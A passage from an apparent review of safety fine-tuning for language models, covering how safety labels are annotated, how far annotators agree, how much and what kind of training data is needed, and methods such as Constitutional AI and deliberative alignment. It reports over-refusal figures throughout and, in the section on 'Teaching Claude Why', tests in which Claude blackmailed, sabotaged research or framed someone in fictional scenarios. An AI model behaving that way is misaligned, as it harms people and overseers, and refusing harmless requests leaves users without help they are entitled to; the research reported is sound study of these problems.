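| Safe answers | Short, fixed refusals | Written by GPT-4 |
| Rank | 1 | 8, or 16 for the largest model |
| Safety tests | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
| Ability tests | Three short language-understanding tasks | Conversation, knowledge, mathematics and code |

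Xue and Mirzasoleiman use their theorem to explain the failure. They suggest that following instructions is simpler than reasoning, so it probably occupies fewer directions and suffers more from any excess rank. The results on larger models count against this explanation. Qwen2.5-7B's score barely changed on MT-Bench, which mainly tests how well a model follows instructions in conversation. The larger models also had a higher rank, which should have made the damage worse according to the theorem.

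Model size is a more likely cause. A smaller model has fewer directions to spare, so even a rank-1 update may interfere with something useful. The choice of ability tests could also matter, because a model that answers mathematics problems well may still do badly on short questions about cause and effect. Rank may contribute too, since Mou and colleagues found that very low ranks reduced ability more. Finally, the experiments with rephrased data suggest that fixed refusals may have done more harm than varied answers.

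Neither study varied these factors one at a time. Training models of several sizes from one family, with the same refusal data, rank and tests, would show whether size is responsible.

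## The safety label: what annotators judge, how far they agree and what it costs

Refusal training and Safe RLHF both rely on safety labels. For refusal training, someone must choose which requests the model should refuse. To train the cost model in Safe RLHF, annotators must judge answers individually and against each other, and they often disagree.

### What the label applies to

A safety label can describe a request, an answer, a request and its answer together, or the difference between two answers. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) describes AIMS, a dataset for which annotators labelled difficult requests without seeing any answer. DICES, analysed in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026), contains 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people who were asked to judge only the model's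 side. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, both from the group behind Safe RLHF, have safe-or-unsafe labels for a request and answer together, plus rankings of answers.

Suppose a user asks how to find the new address of an ex-partner who has cut off contact, and the model declines and suggests going through a lawyer.

| What annotators judge | Likely result for this exchange | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| The request alone | Harmful | AIMS |
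| The model's answer | Safe | DICES |
| Request and answer together | Safe | BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF |
| Two answers to one request | An order, with no fixed boundary | BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF |

Under the BeaverTails guidelines, a question-answer pair can be safe even when the question is harmful, if the answer removes the risk. Ji and colleagues chose this rule because filters that score each sentence separately tend to reject a harmful question however well the model handles it. A pair can also be unsafe when the reply contains nothing harmful by itself, as when a user makes an antisemitic claim and the model replies "I agree!"

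### One question through the BeaverTails procedure

BeaverTails annotation has two stages. In the first, an annotator reads one question with one answer and checks the pair against the 14 categories of harm:

- hate speech and offensive language
- discrimination, stereotypes and injustice
- violence, including incitement and helping others commit it
- financial crime, property crime and theft
- privacy violation
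- drugs, weapons and banned substances
- unethical behaviour without violence
- sexual content
- controversial topics and politics
- misinformation about ethics, law or safety
- terrorism and organised crime
- self-harm
- animal abuse
- child abuse

A pair can belong to several categories. In the second stage, annotators see all the answers to a question with their labels and rank them for harmlessness and for helpfulness. An annotator who thinks a label is wrong can flag it, and the research team then corrects the comparisons that depend on it.

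The question about the ex-partner's address might produce these results:

| Answer | Label | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A explains how to trace the address | Unsafe (privacy violation) | 3rd | 1st |
| B refuses in one sentence | Safe | 2nd | 3rd |
| C refuses, explains the law and suggests a lawyer | Safe | 1st | 2nd |

Answer C ranks above B for harmlessness because the guidelines treat a refusal with guidance or legal facts as safer than a bare refusal. One of the three comparisons is therefore between two safe answers.

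Many of the rules settle questions on which reasonable people disagree. Strong opinions on political topics count as unsafe, as does advice to drive slowly when drunk. The model must refuse to give private contact details, even those of the user's own relatives. A false statement counts as misinformation only if it bears on safety, law or morality, so annotators were to label an invented account of a Ukrainian election as safe.

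The researchers first had annotators judge safety and rank the answers in a single stage. The two teams disagreed so often about what made an answer harmless that much of the ranking data was unusable. They disagreed most about whether a factual error makes an answer harmful and how a model should handle topics such as gun control. Splitting the work into two stages, with a separate question for each category, raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%.

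### The two datasets

*BeaverTails* contains 333,963 labels for 99,734 distinct pairs, each labelled by 3.3 people on average. The first figure is often mistaken for the number of labelled pairs.

| | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 16,851 | 44,600 |
| Distinct question-answer pairs | 99,734 | 265,000 |
| Comparisons | 361,903 for each quality | 166,800 |
| Harm categories | 14 | 19 |
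| Severity levels | None | 3 |
| Annotators | 70 | 28, assisted by GPT-4 |

For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues added severity levels based on who is affected and what response the harm requires. Minor harm needs no outside help, moderate harm needs the authorities or professionals, and severe harm affects whole groups and needs national or international resources. A classifier trained on these grades found 85% of moderate cases but only 47% of minor ones. The cost loss in Safe RLHF uses only the sign of the safety label, so minor and severe violations count the same unless the comparisons separate them.

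The meaning of "helpful" also changed. The BeaverTails guidelines excluded correctness from the helpfulness ranking, while the PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines put accuracy first. Reward models trained on the two datasets' helpfulness rankings therefore learn somewhat different things.

### How far annotators agree

Raw agreement rates are hard to compare because guessing already produces some agreement. Two annotators who picked the more harmful of two answers at random would agree half the time. A common correction is

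$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A value of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For the safe-or-unsafe label in BeaverTails, 55% of labels are "unsafe", so chance agreement is about 51%. The last column below applies the correction to the published rates, with 50% as the chance rate for comparisons.

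| Judgement | Agreement | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails: safe or unsafe | 81.68% | 0.63 |
| BeaverTails: which answer is more helpful | 62.39% | 0.25 |
| BeaverTails: which answer is less harmful | 60.91% | 0.22 |
| Safe RLHF: which answer is more helpful | 69.00% | 0.38 |
| Safe RLHF: which answer is less harmful | 66.53% | 0.33 |
| Safe RLHF: which answer is better overall | 61.65% | 0.23 |

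Annotators agree fairly well on whether an answer is safe, but not on which of two answers is less harmful. The low agreement on harmlessness is surprising because the rules already place every safe answer above every unsafe one. Most disagreement is presumably about pairs with the same label, such as the two refusals in the example.

Dai and colleagues use the last three rows to argue that separating helpfulness from harm makes annotation more reliable. Researchers also approved below 80% of the annotators' work when they gave a single overall preference, compared with at least 90% when they judged the two separately. BeaverTails weakens this argument, because its annotators judged the two qualities separately and agreed no more often than those who gave an overall preference in the Safe RLHF test. The prompts and answers differed, so separation may still help, but it seems to matter less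 than which answers people compare.

#### What random error would mean for a cost model

Suppose each question has a correct answer and every annotator independently gets it wrong with probability $e$. Two annotators then agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. Under this model, the agreement rates in BeaverTails imply an error rate of about 10% for safety labels and 27% for harmlessness comparisons. A majority vote among three people would cut the error rate to about 3% for labels and 18% for comparisons.

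Under the same assumption, and with the agreement in the Safe RLHF data, even a perfect cost model would match a single annotator's comparison only about 79% of the time. The Beaver cost models scored 74% to 76% on comparisons, so most of their apparent mistakes there could be errors in the test data.

For safety labels the limit would be 90%, yet the first Beaver cost model scored 95.62%. The labels for that round may have been less noisy than the agreement rate in the larger dataset suggests. Or the test may have been too easy. Each answer appears in several comparisons, so if the researchers split their data by comparison, the training data already included many of the test answers with their labels.

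### Screening and inspection

The BeaverTails researchers hired annotators through a Chinese firm, AIJet Data. About 200 candidates took a test, and 70 passed by matching at least 90% of the research team's answers. The firm's inspectors then reviewed every batch, and the researchers checked at least 10% of it. They accepted a batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample. During the first two weeks they rejected every batch. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

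A 10% sample gives only a rough check on each batch. If the researchers would agree with 85% of the 500 items in a batch, a sample of 50 will still pass about 22% of the time.

The inspection results help explain how often annotators agree with each other. If two annotators each match the researchers 90% of the time and their disagreements with the researchers are independent, they will match each other $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the time, close to the published 81.68%. Annotators therefore seem to disagree over BeaverTails labels because each sometimes departs independently from the researchers' standard.

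The screening was designed to produce that agreement. Anyone who consistently applied a different standard would have failed the entrance test or had their batches returned. The agreement rate shows that a selected team can learn a particular standard, but not that other people would accept it. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds, which may have narrowed the preferences in the data.

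Inspection became the main bottleneck in the BeaverTails project because each inspector had to consult the researchers frequently. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the group used GPT-4 to recommend a label with an analysis before the annotator decided, and to check 20% of the finished work before human inspectors saw it.

| Compared with researchers | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Project manager | 88.2% |
| GPT-4 | 86.2% |
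| Quality control team | 85.6% |
| Crowdworkers | 83.8% |

GPT-4 agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. The crowdworkers agreed with GPT-4 82.3% of the time, but they saw its recommendations, so this figure does not measure how often the two would agree independently. It does show that the crowdworkers did not accept every recommendation.

### Pay, time and exposure

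Annotators for BeaverTails and Safe RLHF earned an estimated average of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour. Dai and colleagues describe this as 1.98 to 2.56 times the local hourly average, but those multiples correspond to Beijing's hourly minimum wage of $3.55, which the BeaverTails paper cites. The 28 annotators for PKU-SafeRLHF earned $8.02 to $9.07 an hour.

Annotation times in AIMS allow a rough estimate of what BeaverTails labels cost. The median AIMS annotation took 57 seconds, and half took between 34 and 94 seconds, including the time to write a sentence about what the user wanted. BeaverTails annotators wrote nothing, but they had to read an answer of about 60 words and check 14 categories. If their labels also took 57 seconds, each cost 11 to 14 cents in wages, and all 333,963 cost about $37,000 to $48,000.

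The ranking stage adds an unknown amount, because ranking four answers produces six comparisons in one sitting. Another estimate, based on the size of the team, puts wages at $169,000 to $219,000. It assumes that all seventy people worked on the project eight hours a day for exactly two months, or about 43 working days. Neither estimate includes the firm's margin or the researchers' own time.

Labelling at these wages costs little compared with training a large commercial model, though it is not cheap for a university group. The weeks of discussion needed to establish a shared standard are a bigger obstacle, and a developer would have to repeat them for a new kind of harm.

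Labelling also exposes annotators to disturbing material. More than half of the BeaverTails labels were "unsafe". If the work was evenly divided, each of the 70 annotators labelled about 2,600 unsafe question-answer pairs in the first stage alone, including material on self-harm and child abuse. Dai and colleagues report holding regular in-person meetings to reduce stress and build resilience.

### Error, unclear rules or different values

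Oesterling and colleagues write that annotators may disagree because they misunderstand the task, because the rules are ambiguous, or because they hold different values. Better training addresses misunderstandings and clearer rules address ambiguity, but a difference in values requires a decision about whose view should count. Ambiguity and differences in values often overlap, since making a vague rule precise can mean choosing between values.

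A majority vote treats all three in the same way. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators call an answer unsafe. If a cost model trains on every vote, the label terms in its loss are smallest when

$$\sigma(C) = p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad C = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An answer that 60% of people call unsafe gets a cost of 0.41, and one that 90% call unsafe gets 2.20. A majority vote labels both answers unsafe, so training pushes both costs as high as it can. It pushes the cost of an answer that 40% call unsafe as low as it can. The vote therefore turns a small difference of opinion near 50% into a large difference in cost. Oesterling and colleagues list BeaverTails among the datasets that use majority votes.

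#### Reading the rules from the labels

People's explanations of their own judgements can be unreliable, so Oesterling and colleagues inferred each annotator's rules from the labels they gave. They recorded which concepts appear in each text, such as a mention of weapons or a language model changing the subject. For each annotator, they then fitted a simple model that classifies a text as unsafe when certain concepts occur, alone or together. Comparing two annotators' fitted models shows where their rules differ.

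The method was tested on five language models acting as annotators. The simple models reproduced 71% to 83% of the language models' labels. On the drugs and weapons category of BeaverTails, the simple models reproduced about 90% of the original human labels.

That last result suggests a weakness in the labels. If a list of concepts predicts nine out of ten labels, a cost model can do well on this category mainly by detecting what an answer mentions, and may learn little about whether the answer helps someone cause harm. This could contribute to the keyword sensitivity that Pandit and colleagues found in the Safe RLHF cost model.

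Any two of the five language models gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the items. Oesterling and colleagues infer that having different people relabel the smaller, 30,000-item version of BeaverTails could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels. They say BeaverTails lacks detailed guidelines, but its paper includes several pages of them. If the language models labelled without those guidelines, their disagreement may be weak evidence of how often trained annotators who had them would disagree.

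On DICES, the researchers compared each person's inferred rules with rules fitted to expert labels. They found examples of all three kinds of disagreement:

- **Misunderstanding.** Some people called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the model responded safely. A cost model trained on such labels would assign a high cost to good refusals.
- **Ambiguity.** Some objected when the model changed the subject instead of correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts labelled these responses safe, but the rules did not clearly cover them.
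- **Values.** In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat and the model gently moved on to the wonders of nature. Millennials as a group called this unsafe, while older raters tended to accept it.

The flat Earth example shows a group tendency in one conversation, and Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that age causes it. They also acknowledge that their method shows what people disagree about but not why, so whether a disagreement comes from ambiguity or from values remains partly a matter of interpretation.

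Most demographic groups in DICES had rules that flagged conversations the overall majority had labelled safe. A cost model trained on the majority label would not learn those objections. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the missing rules to the majority's. Their rules can only label a text unsafe, so adding more would protect more groups but would probably also increase over-refusal.

#### Relabelling difficult requests

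A vote can also preserve a wrong label if most of the original labellers made the same mistake. AIMS provides some evidence on how common wrong labels are. Ferrao and colleagues trained three small classifiers on part of WildGuardMix, a large safety dataset, and then selected requests from the dataset to which the classifiers gave an average probability of harm between 35% and 65%. Six university students relabelled these requests without seeing the original labels.

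The new label differed for 27.5% of the requests. About 15% of the requests changed from safe to harmful and 12% from harmful to safe. These requests were chosen for their difficulty, so the 27.5% does not estimate the error rate for all of WildGuardMix. The students also disagreed among themselves, with a $\kappa$ of 0.55 after the researchers reduced the four-point scale to safe or harmful. Some of the changes therefore reflect borderline requests rather than corrected errors.

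Labels for disguised requests changed from safe to harmful more often than labels for plain ones, 18.7% compared with 7.0%. Ferrao and colleagues suggest that disguises mislead automated labellers more than people. Such errors are especially damaging to a cost model because they affect the region around zero cost, where the limit takes effect, and train the model to treat some jailbreaks as harmless.

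The students' labels improved training modestly. When Ferrao and colleagues trained the same classifier on the same requests, replacing the original labels with the students' labels raised its average F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.800 to 0.811. Adding the students' descriptions of what each user wanted raised it to 0.822, perhaps because the descriptions explain why two similar requests have different labels. These classifiers judge requests, however, and the experiment did not include training a cost model.

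#### Annotators who disagree with themselves

All of this assumes that each annotator has a settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many do not. In PRISM, a set of ratings of chatbot answers, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100, one annotator rated a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

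Annotators rated three pairs of PluriHarms requests with equivalent meanings. The same person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%, so differences in values between people cannot explain these gaps. Three pairs are a small sample of requests, even with 100 annotators.

The less consistent half of annotators also rated requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. If errors in safety labels skew the same way, a majority vote would not cancel them, and the cost model would learn a boundary that is too permissive.

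The scale may account for part of this pattern. Someone who rates almost everything between 90 and 100 can rarely differ from their own earlier rating by 15 points, so harsh raters will look consistent even if their judgments change. Demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so developers could not easily screen for it when recruiting annotators. Repeating a few items would detect it but would require some extra labels.

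Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators improves a reward model, and the same question remains open for a cost model. Removing inconsistent annotators would make the cost model stricter and might increase over-refusal. The study's data cannot show whether the stricter labels are more accurate.

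## The curated training set: how many examples, of what kind, written by whom

Human safety labels are noisy, and a team can need weeks to agree on a standard for them. How much this matters depends on whether a training method needs many examples, varied examples, or examples that people have written and labelled themselves. The criticism that the protection from safety fine-tuning is limited by its curated data could refer to any of these needs, and a method may have one without the others. A thousand examples may be plenty if they vary enough, and a language model can write all of them.

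### From a hundred thousand examples to a few hundred

While developing Llama 2, Meta tested how the amount of safety data affects a model (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). It fine-tuned the pretrained model six times, each time on about 900,000 helpfulness examples plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. Meta's own reward models then scored the answers. More safety data raised the average safety score and gradually eliminated the worst answers, while average helpfulness stayed about the same.

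Over-refusal also rose, although that average did not show it. On 210 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as one asking for a recipe for "Christmas crack" (a sweet), refusals rose from 15% to 27%. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, they rose from one to eight, or 0.05% of the set, which is too few to affect an average. The model trained on all the safety data also declined to play a character with strong opinions about pizza.

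*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) used far smaller sets, adding between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions. Three models of 7 or 13 billion parameters were trained on this data with rank-4 LoRA. Without safety data, LLaMA-7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially, with almost no change on general benchmarks. But with 2,000, the model was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless questions that resembled unsafe ones. The tests did not include jailbreaks.

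The share of safety data may matter as much as the number of examples. Over-refusal was worst when safety examples made up 9% of the training data in Bianchi and colleagues' study (2,000 examples) and 10% in Llama 2's (all 100,000 examples). In one published example from Llama 2, mixing 1,000 safety examples with 900,000 others barely changed the answer to a request for comedy-roast jokes, and refusals appeared only at 25,000 safety examples. *GR-SAP* (2026) reports that a mix with 10% synthetic safety data was enough to keep a model safe while it learned a new task.

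A developer who starts with a finished assistant needs no general data. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, applied DPO to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 chat models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each training example contained a request, an unsafe answer the model had given to it, and a safe alternative. Attack success rates fell by 10% to 30% on topics and attack styles outside the training data. Most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 examples, except on the smallest Qwen model, which kept improving steadily. At cloud prices, the largest of these runs would cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one.

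The side effects of adding more data varied widely between models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones after nearly 4,000 examples. The 8-billion-parameter version refused 35% of them after 50,000 examples, and 70% of the prompts in a harder set. The largest Qwen model's refusal rate stayed stable even after 100,000 examples.

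Annotating a few thousand examples is also cheap. At the earlier estimate of 11 to 14 cents in wages per BeaverTails label, three labels for each of 2,000 examples would cost $660 to $840. That excludes the work of agreeing on a standard, but it weakens the objection that safety fine-tuning needs a large annotation budget.

*Safety at One Shot* (2026) used even less data, training models on a single refusal after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples had damaged their safety. Refusals written by four different language models worked, and the paper concludes that a refusal's meaning matters more than its wording or author. *DataRx* (2026) offers a possible explanation for such results: later training mainly shapes behaviour and does not have to reteach knowledge from pretraining, so a model that has become unsafe may still know what is harmful. Restoring a behaviour is probably easier than creating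 it, so one example may not be enough for a model with no earlier safety training.

### Choosing a thousand examples

Small sets often come from much larger ones. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, built a set of 1,000 examples for reasoning models in five steps:

1. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 public sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961.
2. GPT-4o sorted the requests into eight categories of harm, each with a written safety policy.
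3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, read each request with its policy and wrote a chain of thought and an answer.
4. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the relevant policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 earned full marks on all three.
5. The researchers removed examples from over-represented sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

They then fine-tuned all the weights of five DeepSeek reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Across the five models, the share of safe answers rose by an average of 40 percentage points. It rose from 35.8% to 90.3% for the smallest model and from 68.4% to 96.1% for the largest. Reasoning accuracy fell by 1.1 points on average.

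Wang and colleagues also compared STAR-1 with SafeChain, the larger set of safety reasoning examples used in the safety tax experiments. The table gives the average share of safe answers on four tests.

| Training data | Examples | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, random sample | 1,000 | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| SafeChain, all | 40,000 | 71.3% | 70.6% |
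| STAR-1 method, lower-scoring examples | 1,000 | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 90.3% | 93.3% |

Using forty times as much SafeChain data raised safety by only about four points, while replacing it with 1,000 STAR-1 examples raised safety by about 20 points. Selecting a small set saves training time and human labour, but it still requires a large pool of candidates. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 41 answers for every one in the final STAR-1 set.

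### Does variety matter more than volume?

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues varied the number of topics in their training data from 1 to 6 and the number of attack styles from 1 to 12. More variety helped in some cases, but not significantly, and the number of examples had a stronger effect.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion with a finer measure of variety in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, some of which people can interpret. For example, one feature responds to biological weapons and another to pornographic terms. They counted a feature as safety-related if it was active more often on safety data than on general instructions. Their algorithm then repeatedly chose the request that added the most new safety features per word.

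The model trained on this selection gave unsafe answers 8.9% of the time on average over six tests, compared with 13.1% for a random selection. Each set had 1,200 examples. Without the adjustment for length, the algorithm favoured long requests, which were often jailbreaks, and the model did worse on plain harmful requests. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose a set with poor coverage, which averaged 13.2%, almost the same as random selection. They take this bad result as support for their measure, but the number of features covered can't fully explain the results if poor coverage does about as well as random selection.

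The two studies do not directly conflict, because Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues started from models with extensive safety training, which had presumably covered most topics already, while Li and colleagues started from a model with no safety training. Six broad topics may also contain much of the variety that matters.

The grammatical form of training examples can limit what a model learns from them. Bianchi and colleagues trained one set of models on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, and another on the same requests phrased as instructions to write a guide. The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often, even though the topics and the number of examples were the same. Mixing the two forms worked about as well as using instructions alone, so fixing the problem did not require examples of new kinds of harm.

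Li and colleagues' full dataset, *Less is Safer* (LIS), combines 1,200 harmful requests with 1,200 harmless ones that resemble them. They compared it with two larger sets, TRIDENT-Edge and WildJailbreak, by training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Neither model had prior safety training.

| Training data | Examples | Llama: unsafe answers | Llama: over-refusal | Qwen: unsafe answers | Qwen: over-refusal |
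|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIS | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 9.7% | 15.9% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random sample | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% | 5.1% | 35.4% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 2.8% | 40.4% |
| WildJailbreak, random sample | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% | 10.2% | 33.2% |
| WildJailbreak, all | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 10.1% | 28.5% |

LIS had the best combined score on both models, but TRIDENT-Edge left fewer unsafe answers. A developer who cared mainly about preventing harm might still choose TRIDENT-Edge, although the model would then refuse 40% to 50% of these difficult harmless requests. More WildJailbreak data did help on Llama, where the full set cut unsafe answers from 17.7% to 10.8%, but it made almost no difference on Qwen.

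### Reasons and harmless look-alikes

Explaining a refusal may show a model which feature of the request was the problem, whereas a bare refusal shows only what to do with that one request. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the chains of thought from STAR-1 and training on the answers alone.

| Model | Before training | With reasoning | Answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.1% |
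| DeepSeek-Qwen 7B, reasoning | 45.4% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-Llama 8B, reasoning | 55.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instruction | 81.6% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction | 80.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction | 85.0% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

Including reasoning in the training examples helped the reasoning models, especially the smallest, but the instruction models became safer without it. Training data apparently work best in the form the model already uses. Xie and colleagues' experiment with rephrased refusals also suggested this, although they measured lost reasoning ability.

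Harmless look-alikes teach the model which requests it should still answer. To make them, Li and colleagues had the language model Gemini 3.0 Flash rewrite harmless requests until a safety classifier flagged them. Gemini also checked that the requests were still harmless, and wrote answers that dealt with the harmless part and avoided or redirected anything risky. They then trained Llama separately on each of the dataset's two types of example, using 2,400 examples each time.

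| Training data | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Look-alikes only | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |

Replacing half the harmful requests with harmless look-alikes halved over-refusal but raised the share of unsafe answers by about two percentage points. Wang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they added 915 look-alikes to STAR-1. Over-refusal fell from 31.1% to 21.9% across two models, and the share of safe answers fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

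Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, however, advise against mixing safe requests into DPO training. The benefit of including them may therefore depend on the training method, or on how closely they resemble harmful requests.

### Training on the test or on the reasons behind it

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied harmful actions that a model takes without a user asking for them. In their tests, Anthropic's Claude worked towards a goal in a fictional scenario and had an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in 22% of cases.

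One remedy was to generate similar scenarios and train the model on transcripts in which it behaved well. This worked much better when the transcripts also included ethical reasons for its choices.

| Training data | Size | Harmful actions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
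| Similar scenarios with reasons, larger set | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the last dataset, a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, so the conversations look quite unlike the test. Training on them achieved the same result with one twenty-eighth of the text. It also improved behaviour on a separate automated audit covering many other situations, whereas training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits.

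Claude also rewrote each answer in the training data to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, barely better than with no training, so the advice format alone does not explain the result. The quality of the reasons seems to matter more than the unfamiliar setting.

Training on documents other than example conversations also helped. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on synthetic documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

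They attribute the original failure to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat without tools. They think the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories. Training on chat exercises reduced the misbehaviour somewhat faster when the exercises included tool definitions, even though the tools were useless for the task.

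Situations missing from the training data did cause failures, which supports the argument from coverage. But the developers could fix those failures without adding examples of the missing situations, which weakens the argument. The evidence comes from one company's models and does not measure refusal of harmful requests. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow weakness, such as one specific jailbreak.

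### Replacing human labels with written rules

People wrote little of the training text in these newer experiments. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe answers that Bianchi and colleagues used, and the researchers reviewed them. Two small open models wrote the safe answers for the DPO study. Meta relied more on people, but it stopped collecting written demonstrations after a few thousand because the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

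Llama 2's developers also used context distillation. They put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a harmful request and recorded the model's answer. They then trained the model to give that answer without the instruction, but only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the answer originally given without the instruction. Several later methods do the same with a detailed set of rules in place of the short instruction.

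#### Constitutional AI

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 to train a harmless model without human labels for harm. It has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request.
2. The model criticises its answer according to one of a list of written principles, then revises it. It may repeat this several times with different principles.
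3. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised answers.
4. The new model writes two answers to each request, and a language model judges which one better follows a principle.
5. These judgements train a reward model, which guides reinforcement learning.

For the earlier request for an ex-partner's address, the first answer might explain how to trace it, the criticism would be that this invades the ex-partner's privacy, and the revised answer would decline to help and suggest a lawyer. In the original project, people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

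#### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI's rule-based rewards, published in 2024, replace a general judgement of harm with narrow yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "refuses the request" or "lectures the user". Developers write rules that say which combinations are best for each kind of request. A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

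$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from an ordinary reward model. The weights $w_i$ are fitted to synthetic answers whose correct order follows from the rules.

Suppose that, for the request about the address, refusing has a weight of 2, lecturing $-1$ and giving instructions for tracing $-4$.

| Answer | Refuses | Lectures | Gives instructions | Rule score |
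|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.76 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Instructions for tracing | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.95 | $-3.86$ |

For a harmless request, the rules would penalise refusal instead. If the developer later decides that refusals should be shorter, it can change a rule and refit the weights, whereas a cost model fitted to human comparisons would need new comparisons. The method still used a few hundred human-labelled answers to tune the instructions given to the grading model.

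#### Deliberative alignment

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI described in December 2024, trains a reasoning model to recall written safety policies and apply them before it answers:

1. A reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant policy, and writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy.
2. A judge model that can also see the policy discards poor results.
3. Developers remove the policy from the request and fine-tune the model on what remains, so it has to learn the policy's content.
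4. Reinforcement learning follows, with a judge model that scores answers against the policy.

Wang and colleagues modelled STAR-1 on this method because OpenAI's version relies on private data and an expensive training process. STAR-1 uses only supervised fine-tuning, and its chains of thought come from a model other than the ones being trained.

#### Self-generated safety traces

ThinkSafe, a 2026 method, has the model write its own chains of thought. The developer steers the model towards refusal, records the reasoning and answers it produces, and then fine-tunes the model on those records. The training text therefore resembles the model's normal output.

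Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested ThinkSafe and STAR-1 on newer reasoning models, using 2,500 difficult harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by the over-refusal rate.

| Model | Before | After STAR-1 | After ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% / 6.0% | 41.0% / 45.5% | 30.9% / 44.6% |
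| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% / 38.5% | 35.8% / 45.3% | 40.8% / 40.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% / 44.9% | 71.7% / 14.8% | 18.8% / 52.3% |

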